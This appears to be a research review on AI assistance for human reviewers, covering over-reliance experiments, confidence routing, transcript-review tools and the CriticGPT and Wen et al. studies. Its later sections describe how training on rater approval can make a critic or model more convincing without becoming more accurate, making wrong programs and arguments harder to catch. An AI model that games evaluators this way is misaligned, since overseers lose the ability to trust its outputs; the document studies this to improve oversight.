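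Relying too much on the AI's subtasks could also mislead people when its overall answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini correctly concluded that it was Nicolas Winding Refn, but the assisted raters saw its subtasks instead of this conclusion. The suggested answers gave each of the three assisted raters a different starting point, such as a film-maker born in 1909, and each arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three unassisted raters found Refn.

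### Differences between tasks

The small overall changes conceal much larger ones on individual datasets. This table shows the percentage of correct group verdicts on seven of them, using only the items that the researchers kept for testing:

| Task | Raters alone | With candidate answers | With subtasks | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to treat groups of people differently (Diff-Aware) | 37.9 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 84.5 | 72.4 |
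| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 39.9 | 41.6 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| Which reply a user preferred (Attune) | 46.1 | 50.2 | 44.7 | 53.4 | 48.8 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 71.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| Deceptive messages (Liar's Bench) | 46.9 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 42.6 |
| Plans for a household robot (SafeAgentBench) | 84.7 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.6 |
| Factual questions (FACTS) | 80.4 | 53.3 | 76.7 | 81.2 | 89.2 |

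On the eighth dataset, SHADE-Arena, raters read records of AI agents at work and judged whether each agent was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy rose from about 61% to 66% with candidate answers and to 72% with subtasks.

Assistance helped most on Diff-Aware, which draws on legislation and medical sources. Raters knew little about these questions and both models did much better on them, so following the AI was a good strategy. Even so, raters given candidate answers scored well below Sonnet.

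The fall on FACTS has a different cause. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when they answered these questions by themselves, but not when they assisted raters. Sonnet's candidate answers were therefore much worse than the 81.2% in the table suggests, and many raters accepted them. Shi and colleagues also used the version with search to split items into those the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. As a result, at least 17 of the 27 points that raters lost on FACTS are counted as losses on items where the AI was right, even though the raters had followed wrong advice. Without FACTS, the 7.3-point gain from candidate answers would have been larger.

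The results on robot plans matter most for safety. Raters had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. When the plans spelled out each step in detail, unassisted raters let through 10.3% of the unsafe ones, compared with 18.8% for raters with candidate answers and 15.1% for those with subtasks. Both assisted groups judged safe plans more accurately than unassisted raters did, so their overall accuracy was about the same as that of unassisted raters.

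The reason may be that Sonnet was more permissive than the unassisted raters, so raters who moved towards its view would approve more plans, both safe and unsafe. On tasks that named specific objects and actions, Sonnet accepted 48 unsafe tasks that the unassisted raters rejected, and rejected only two that they accepted. It also accepted 15 safe tasks that they had wrongly refused, and wrongly refused one that they had accepted. Whether greater permissiveness is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does. A robot that refuses a harmless chore is a nuisance, but one that carries out a dangerous task could injure someone.

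### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues did not show that they assigned raters to the three conditions at random. They collected the data for each condition in a separate study, so the raters may have differed as well as the assistance. Within a dataset, no rater worked in more than one condition.

Differences in ability are unlikely to explain the main result. A less able group would do worse on every kind of item, whereas the assisted raters did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right. The results for robot plans are less certain, because they fit both over-reliance and a chance difference between small groups of people. Only 11 people made the unassisted judgements on that dataset, about 175 each. If they were unusually cautious, they would have rejected more plans than other raters, both safe and unsafe, with or without an AI.

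Errors in the reference answers could exaggerate the effect too. Suppose the labels for a yes-or-no task were no better than coin tosses. Raters who agreed with the AI more often would score lower on items where the AI was "wrong" and higher where it was "right", even though nobody's judgement had become better or worse. No dataset is likely to be that bad, but Attune comes closest. Its labels record which reply one person preferred after seeing an earlier conversation that the raters did not see. Shi and colleagues would accept at most a tenth of all the labels being wrong. If that many were wrong, and the AI gave the true answer on every mislabelled item, those items would make up more than a quarter of the AI's apparent errors.

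The researchers found such problems when choosing examples to describe. They dropped one item in which a robot had to slice a potato "without guidance", because it was debatable whether the robot should refuse. In another, raters seemed to have over-relied on an AI that called an agent's behaviour suspicious, but the agent really had leaked data.

The researchers also caught two errors of their own that had distorted the comparison. On FACTS, older data had given the unassisted groups an average of 7.26 votes per question, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted groups. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this made the unassisted raters look better than they were. On CulturalBench, the researchers' software had discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because people typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers from people with subtasks. This accounted for most of the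 apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset. The published figures correct both errors, but mistakes like these can easily produce an effect of a few points.

The effects may not be the same size in ordinary review of model outputs. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models do badly on, and rejected datasets on which a model scored 70% or more. The raters were members of the public, who might find a wrong answer harder to spot than a programmer reviewing code would. Each method also used a different AI model, so the experiment can't show whether subtasks are better than candidate answers or whether Gemini is a better assistant than Sonnet.

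Neither method was a written critique. Candidate answers and subtasks suggest a conclusion, whereas a critic lists problems and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. A wrong critic either reports a problem that doesn't exist or misses one that does. The reviewer can check a reported problem against the answer, but nothing draws their attention to a missed one. The robot plans are the closest parallel to a missed problem, because a reason for accepting an unsafe plan leaves out the danger. Nobody has yet published results for reviewers with a critic that are split in the same way, by whether the assistance was right or wrong.

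### Help when the AI is unsure

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave raters help from GPT-5-mini only on the questions where the model was least confident. Raters saw its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. On 122 test questions, the average accuracy of individual raters rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone.

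The gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions that the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and only the first of these increases was statistically significant. Weighting them by how often the AI was right gives

0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 ≈ 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points

so about two-thirds of the gain came from the questions that the AI answered correctly.

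The raters' lead over the AI is less than one question out of 122, so it isn't evidence of complementarity. The team gain was also smaller when raters voted in groups. Their accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, because voting had already removed some of the mistakes that individuals made alone.

Unlike Shi and colleagues, these researchers did not find that assistance made people worse when the AI was wrong. One possible reason is that they selected questions on which the AI was unsure. When an AI is unsure, its second answer is more likely to be right, and its explanations may be less one-sided. The most harmful errors may be those an AI makes confidently, as when Sonnet gave the wrong answer on the eating-disorder conversation a 95% chance of being right. But the two studies also used different models, questions and numbers of candidate answers, and 122 questions are too few to rule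 out a moderate loss.

Raters still showed some sign of over-reliance. They tended to settle on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when it was correct. Shi and colleagues later put the answers in random order, but their raters still usually chose the wrong answer that the AI favoured.

In the earlier study, splitting the work into subtasks failed badly on questions about deception. GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about a conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people were given the wrong questions. They answered the subtasks that GPT-5-mini was unsure of, and it then combined all the answers into a verdict. None of the verdicts on the 17 deception questions was correct, although GPT-5-mini had answered 14 of them correctly by itself. Shi and colleagues had Gemini explain how each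 subtask related to the overall question, and their raters did not have the same problem.

### Advice that is almost always wrong

People may also become less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that an AI model would almost always get wrong.

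In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask for its advice declined 3% of the time. Across the experiments, when accuracy did not affect their pay, participants with access to AI were right on 9.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Participants with access therefore abandoned some answers they would have got right alone. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

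Paying participants ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one helped a little. Those with AI asked for its advice less often and gave more correct answers. But even with a reminder of the payments before every question, they declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for participants without AI. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared automatically, as a critic's comments usually do.

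The experiments show how people respond to bad advice, not how often real assistants give it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right. The result still matters for review because when a reviewer says "I can't tell", a company can send the answer to someone with more knowledge instead of training a model on a guess.

### The average over many experiments

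*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest check on these results, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than the human alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and 0.23 lower than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (0.07 to 0.39).

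These averages don't separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, so they can't measure over-reliance directly. But they depend strongly on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination outscored the human by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

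In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Only people who knew something about the task could tell when the AI was wrong.

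The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of human and AI fell 0.27 short of the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a piece of writing, the combination came out 0.19 ahead, although this lead could be due to chance. Scoring an answer or choosing between two answers belongs to the first type, and writing a critique is closer to the second. This pattern fits the evidence on AI assistance, which is stronger for writing critiques than for reaching verdicts.

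These results may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in that review. Researchers told participants the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. Without this feedback, people have little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both, the combination tended to do better, by 0.30, but the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48.

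None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study saw the right answer after every question and did achieve complementarity, but they hardly improved as they went along. Reviewers of model outputs rarely get such feedback, because a company that already had the right answers would have less need for their verdicts. But a company could mix in some outputs with known flaws and tell reviewers afterwards which flaws they and the assistant had missed. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly, which would show whether people can learn from it to catch an assistant's mistakes.

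## What the reviewer is shown and when

Whether reviewers follow an AI's mistakes depends partly on how much of its work they see. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by showing groups of raters different parts of the same AI output. On the items where the AI's confidence was lowest, raters did best when they saw the sources it had found but not its conclusion. This advantage disappeared in a later round, when the raters had become more accurate.

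### A fact-checking assistant

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an example they wrote, a user asks why some lakes are green, the answer mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater has to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The reference label for each sentence was the majority label of three people trained in fact-checking. The raters in the experiment came from Prolific and could search the web, but the researchers did not select them for fact-checking skill.

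The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to follow five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which have to match the search results word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It labels each claim and then the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

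The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The most common label became the AI's verdict, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs labelled a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. Confidence could not fall below 50% because the AI used only two labels. Confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

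### Routing by confidence

Because the AI's confidence was informative, Jain and colleagues used it to decide who should judge each sentence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of unassisted people. They call this hybridization, and other researchers call it routing.

The rule sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. Both did worse than on the full set, but the AI's accuracy fell by 27 points and the human majority's by only 9. Replacing the AI's verdicts with the human ones on these 280 sentences adds

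(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

to the AI's overall accuracy of 87.7%, which gives 89.3%. The gain is small because 85% of the verdicts stay the same, but it removes about an eighth of the AI's errors.

When people judging these 280 sentences could also see the AI's evidence, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of them, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Humans and AI together therefore did better than either alone, even though the AI was much more accurate than people on the full set.

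Both figures may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. The exact value did not matter much, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. A larger problem is that the 89.3% and the 91.3% come from different rounds of the study. People from earlier rounds could take part again in the later one, so some of the two-point difference may come from practice. In a round after that, unassisted raters reached 90.3% with the same threshold.

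Routing has worked less well elsewhere. Shi and colleagues tested it in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of its two sources. The AI's confidence was only a moderate guide to whether it was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time; chance would give 50%.

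The difference may arise because Jain and colleagues studied a single task, where a confidence of 62% meant roughly the same thing for every sentence. Shi and colleagues fitted each rule to several datasets at once, and a threshold that suits questions about culture may not suit plans for a robot.

### Ten conditions

To find out which kind of help worked best, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups with no overlap, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite labels. The parts were:

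- search results, meaning the AI's queries and short extracts from the pages it found
- evidence, meaning the quotations it selected, with links (raters who saw evidence also saw the search results)
- reasoning, meaning the list of claims and an explanation for each
- labels, such as "accurate", described to raters as predictions that could be wrong
- confidence, given both as a level and as a percentage, such as "low (65%)"

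The results below are for individual raters on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Where Jain and colleagues report only a statistical test, the table gives the direction of any significant change from working alone.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
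| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, labels and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Overall label and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Overall label alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Reasoning or confidence without labels (two groups) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
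| Two outputs arguing for opposite labels | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, because the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences:

0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × 45% ≈ 69.8%

Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and labels gained about 15 points in accuracy where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, they were slightly more accurate overall than unassisted raters, but the difference was not significant. Raters who saw only search results and evidence gained 8 points where the AI was right and lost nothing where it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

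Showing raters that the AI was unsure did not protect them from its mistakes. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on all 280 sentences, but where it was wrong, raters who saw its label and confidence score still did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Raters who saw only the label also did worse, though the difference was not quite significant. The confidence score may therefore have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

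Warnings did not prevent over-reliance either. The raters' tutorial included a warning that the assistant was still learning and made mistakes. The box with its output was headed "Experimental" and had a notice that the contents could be misleading.

### Why evidence may work better than a verdict

An AI can find the right source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the source can reach a different conclusion, but one who also sees the AI's explanation and label has to notice the mistake and reject both.

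In the researchers' sample output, the AI's explanation omits relevant evidence that appears in its own quotations. The AI is checking a claim that strawberries supply a significant portion of the vitamin C people need in a day. It calls the claim accurate, citing a source that gives 58.8 mg per 100 g, compared with an adult's daily need of 40 mg. But one of the quotations gives a wide range, generally 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. At 5 mg, 100 g of strawberries would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The claim may still be fair, but a rater who reads the quotations can see this complication.

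Jain and colleagues can't say how often this happened, because they sorted sentences by whether the AI's final label was right and did not check whether its evidence was sound. The evidence groups may also have done better simply because they spent more time. Every form of help made people slower, and evidence slowed them more than some other forms did, perhaps because people followed the links. But extra time can't be the whole explanation, since raters who saw only search results took the longest and did no better than those working alone.

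An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared ways of helping people check facts. According to Jain and colleagues, it found that showing people retrieved passages avoided over-reliance. The DeepMind experiment tests the same idea on sentences where the AI is unsure and its explanations are therefore more likely to be wrong.

The evidence that labels with reasoning cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Where the AI was wrong, seeing evidence, reasoning and labels roughly halved the odds of a correct verdict, and a difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which means that a difference at least that large would occur about 2% of the time if evidence made no difference. But the researchers compared nine forms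 of help with the unassisted group. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

The nine comparisons share one unassisted group, so they are not independent, but a single result of this strength among nine is weak support. Showing reviewers evidence was also significantly better than only two of the other forms of help, the label with confidence and the opposing arguments.

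A further test, in which raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, supports the same view. Those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without assistance 68.9%, a smaller difference that was not significant. Raters shown evidence, reasoning and labels still relied on them too much. On sentences the AI got wrong, their odds of a correct verdict were about two-thirds lower than those of unassisted raters who could earn the same bonus. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on those sentences from 61.4% to 67.1%, so people had some room to try harder.

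### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then done this task or similar ones for other teams. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the round that compared the different forms of help.

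With these raters, evidence made no significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including labels and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those who worked alone. Leaving out the confidence made the harm smaller and no longer significant. Routing still worked. With the same 62% threshold, the combined accuracy of human and AI was as follows:

| What the human raters saw | Combined accuracy |
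|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and labels | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, labels and confidence | 88.9% |

All four figures are higher than the AI's 87.7%, so nearly all the benefit in this round came from choosing which sentences to give to people rather than from assisting them.

A simple model shows why the same display could do more harm to better raters. Suppose a rater adopts the AI's label on a random 30% of sentences and otherwise relies on their own judgement. On sentences where the AI is right 60.5% of the time, a rater who scores 67.3% alone would fall to

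0.7 × 67.3% + 0.3 × 60.5% ≈ 65.3%

and one who scores 74.1% alone would fall to

0.7 × 74.1% + 0.3 × 60.5% ≈ 70.0%

The better rater loses twice as much because they give up better judgements. Less practised raters may also have learned something useful from the AI's evidence and reasoning, which would have offset their smaller loss. A practised rater who already knows how to find good sources would gain less from being given a list of them.

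The third round does not prove that practice caused the change, because the researchers did not follow a fixed group of people and less accurate raters may have dropped out. It is also unclear how much majority votes improved, because Jain and colleagues report 85.8% accuracy on the full set for the third round but two different figures for the first, 80.6% and 84.7%. The change in individual accuracy is clearer, and it is large enough to show that a test on new raters may not predict accuracy a few months later.

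The best display also depends on which items people judge. In the third round, assisted raters were more accurate than unassisted ones over the full set of sentences, because following the AI usually led them to the right answer. They were still no more accurate than the AI alone. A company might therefore find that labels help when people review everything, but that the same labels do harm when people review only the cases where the AI is unsure.

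### Arguments on both sides

In the ten-way comparison, one group of raters saw two AI outputs for each sentence, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each output had its own evidence, reasoning and labels. Showing both sides avoided the over-reliance caused by a single output of this kind, but raters also lost the benefit of AI help where the AI was right. This group had the lowest overall score, 64.9%, though not significantly below the unassisted score.

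Jain and colleagues suggest two reasons why this was a poor test of debate. They had not trained the AI to argue for both labels. Debate also gave raters twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and some may have ignored it.

The same trade-off appears in earlier work. Jain and colleagues cite Si and colleagues, among others, as finding that opposing explanations reduce over-reliance but make people more likely to reject correct advice. In Recchia and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment, paired arguments likewise helped people when the AI was wrong but did not help significantly overall. Two-sided arguments may therefore suit a task where accepting a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, these experiments give little reason to prefer two-sided arguments.

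### Judging before or after the AI

In the DeepMind experiments, the AI's output appeared above the sentence and the rating scale, so raters could read it before forming their own view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which Jain and colleagues cite, found that requiring people to make an initial decision before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance on it.

Reviewers who commit to a judgment before consulting the AI can still be influenced by it. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, everyone gave probabilities before talking to the AI, and they still tended to move towards its wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether they would have moved further if they hadn't given probabilities first.

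A first verdict has another use, even if the reviewer later abandons it. It gives the company a judgement that the AI has not influenced, and disagreements between the two show which items need another look. For example, suppose a reviewer is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items, the AI is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

of items. A company that sent those to a second reviewer would miss only the 2% of items on which the first reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. If the reviewer saw the AI's verdict first and always accepted it, there would be no disagreements, and all of the AI's errors would pass unnoticed. Real reviewers and AIs share more errors than this, so the benefit would be smaller.

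When the task is to write a critique, looking for problems before seeing the AI's critique may also keep the reviewer from looking only where the AI looked. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers found fewer issues of their own when they started from GPT-4's review. They might have found more if they had made their own list first, but the researchers did not test that order. It would take longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before getting any help.

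A company also has to decide whether the AI's comments should already be in the review form when the reviewer opens it. Contractors using CriticGPT had to delete its false alarms from a pre-filled form, whereas reviewers in the 2022 experiment on summaries had to copy in any comment they wanted to use. If reviewers tend to leave the form as they find it, pre-filling it should let more false alarms through, and requiring them to copy comments should leave out more real flaws. These two studies can't test that prediction, because they used different critics and tasks and neither varied the form.

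Another option is to show help only when a reviewer asks for it. This might preserve more independent judgement, but only if reviewers sometimes choose not to ask. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film details, advice given on request reduced "I don't know" answers as much as advice that appeared automatically.

### Displays for long agent transcripts

A fact-checker can show all its evidence for one sentence on a single screen. The transcript of an AI agent, which records its messages and actions, can run to hundreds of pages, so a reviewer needs a summary to decide what to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that turns such a transcript into an interactive timeline.

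The user defines the kinds of activity to look for, such as debugging or writing up. A language model then labels each step of the transcript, and the tool shows these labels alongside recorded facts, such as when a person sent the agent a message. A reviewer can click on a label to read the original passage. The tool's announcement, the AI Security Institute's *Transect* (2026), says reviewers must be able to check these passages because a model's judgements of a transcript can be wrong or misleading.

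Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the tool on one run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens. The timeline shows a long opening period of setting up permissions and tools, and most of the later work went into writing and reviewing the manuscript. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", which suggests the agent spent little effort on new ideas.

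That conclusion depends on the labels. Each output received only one main label, so the tool could miss an idea that came up during other work. The model labelled every output five times and chose the same label each time for 81.7% of them. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but the model could make the same mistake five times. The same model, Claude Opus 4.7, also ran the agent, so the labels may share some of the agent's blind spots. Pilditch and colleagues say that checking the labels' accuracy would require comparing them with labels from human experts.

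No one has yet shown that Transect helps its users. Its developers offer a worked example but no comparison between reviewers who used Transect and reviewers who read the transcript another way. Such a comparison is worth running because Transect shows reviewers an AI's interpretation with links to the evidence, and raters in DeepMind's fact-checking study over-relied on the AI even when its sources were on the same screen. Researchers could hide a known problem in a transcript, give one group of reviewers the full timeline and another the same timeline without the model's labels, and compare how many in each group found it.

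## When the reviewers also train the model

The experiments on over-reliance and displays mostly scored raters against labels from other people. But in the CriticGPT experiments, the reviewers, the judges and the people whose ratings trained the critic all came from one pool of contractors, which also produced training data for ChatGPT. If these contractors shared a mistaken belief about code, it could affect both the critic's training and its testing, and the results would not reveal it.

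### One pool of contractors

McAleese and colleagues relied on the pool at every stage:

1. Contractors rated ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the ratings.
2. They inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
3. They rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings.
4. They wrote critiques themselves, with and without CriticGPT's help.
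5. They compared the critiques by people, models and teams, which produced the published preference rates.

The researchers also trained CriticGPT's reward model partly on ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers. It could therefore learn the contractors' general taste in answers as well as their views on critiques.

These overlaps don't all favour the critic:

| Overlap | Possible distortion | Who benefits |
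|---|---|---|
| The same pool inserted bugs for training and for testing | The test bugs resemble the ones CriticGPT learned from | CriticGPT |
| The same pool rated critiques for training and in the final comparison | CriticGPT has learned what these raters like, including any false claims they tend to believe | CriticGPT and the human-CriticGPT team |
| The same pool wrote critiques and judged them | Judges overlook the problems that the writers overlooked, so an incomplete critique looks complete | Unassisted contractors |
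| The same pool trained ChatGPT and reviewed its code | Training has removed many of the mistakes these people notice and left more of the ones they miss | AI critics, on ordinary ChatGPT code |

The last distortion matters little for the detected bugs, because a contractor had already noticed every one of them. Nobody has measured any of these effects.

One result suggests that CriticGPT's lead over people doesn't come entirely from its training on the raters' preferences. For inserted bugs, contractors also preferred ChatGPT's critiques to human ones, even though ChatGPT had no special training as a critic. But ChatGPT had been trained on ratings of its answers from the same pool of contractors, so its style may have suited these raters too.

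Among other precautions, McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques blind. This prevented them from deliberately favouring colleagues or models, though they may sometimes have guessed the source from a critique's length or style. For items in the training data that both models and contractors had critiqued, the models' critiques averaged 310 tokens and the contractors' averaged 126.

Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques. They were not allowed to rate them in the evaluation, but in the training data, the contractor who had inserted a bug rated their own description of it alongside three critiques by models. Inflated ratings in that data could have taught the reward model to favour critiques that resembled the contractors' own.

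The description of the known bug kept raters from overlooking it just because the critique's writer had, but didn't help with other bugs in the same program. Finally, contractors had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced reviewer checked some of their work (14% of tasks for the median contractor). None of these precautions would catch a false claim that most of the pool believed.

### Training a critic to be believed

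The most serious problem is that the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors prefer, then tested it partly by asking whether contractors preferred its critiques. A critic can do well on such a test by writing convincing critiques, even if they are wrong.

Suppose a critic makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. If raters accept all 60 true claims and half of the 40 false ones, they accept 80 claims, so the critic's measured precision is 80% even though its true precision is 60%.

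Now suppose its developers train it to increase the share of claims that raters accept. Only the 20 rejected claims count against it, and it could get rid of them in three ways:

| | True claims | False claims that raters accept | False claims that raters reject | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| Critic drops the rejected claims | 60 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
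| Critic replaces them with true claims | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Critic replaces them with convincing false claims | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

All three changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to produce whichever is easiest to learn. If making a false claim sound plausible is easier than finding another real bug, the critic may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Training also won't remove the 20 false claims that raters already accept. Raters may also reject some true claims because they are hard to follow, a case the example leaves out, and training would then discourage those claims.

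If the same raters tested the critic, its measured precision would rise from 80% to 100% in all three cases. Raters from a different pool would reveal the difference between the cases only if they didn't believe the same false claims.

This casts some doubt on the finding that CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT, because that finding also depends on what contractors recognised as false. CriticGPT may have invented fewer bugs, invented bugs that were harder to recognise as false, or both.

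### Why a known bug is a safer test

When contractors judged whether a critique had caught a known bug, they compared its comments with a written description of that bug, so they didn't have to decide whether an unfamiliar claim was true. A critic can't score better on this question by making a false claim more convincing, because the claim still won't match the description. In the example above, replacing rejected claims with true ones might raise the number of known bugs caught, but replacing them with convincing false ones would not.

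The finding that CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than unassisted contractors is less exposed to circularity than the finding that raters preferred its critiques, but it still has weaknesses. A rater might give credit for a vague comment, such as a warning that a line "may be insecure", because the bug seems obvious after reading its description. The measure also ignores false alarms. It was the researchers' main measure for most of the project, so they may have made choices that suited inserted bugs better than natural ones.

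McAleese and colleagues also ran a test whose right answers did not depend on contractors' opinions. They had a model generate many solutions to each of a set of difficult competition-programming problems, then used automatic tests to pick one solution that passed and one that failed for each problem. Contractors from the same pool had 20 minutes to decide which of the two was correct, without running the code.

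Showing contractors critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect the critic had too little computation for the task. They generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs.

The critic was an early version without the later search procedure, so the result is weak evidence of how the finished CriticGPT would have done. The contractors also could not run code, though they could in the main experiment. But this was the paper's most direct test of whether a critic leads people to better verdicts, and it found no clear benefit.

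### What happened when models trained on human-like judgements

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is a widely cited test of whether RLHF teaches models to convince people rather than to be right. It had no critic. The researchers trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

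The experiments used three training rewards, two for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from a model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from a model that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots. In programming, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule imitated the human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

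The evaluators were 35 freelancers for reading and 10 students for programming. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which:

| Task and reward | Change in approval of all outputs (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
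| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% that Wen and colleagues report are percentage points. Accuracy barely changed. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each of them, compared with 540 seconds before training, so they didn't put in less effort.

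In the reading task, the evaluators were different people from those whose judgements had shaped the rewards. If these results hold up, they suggest that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses that many people share, so using different raters would not be enough to prevent this.

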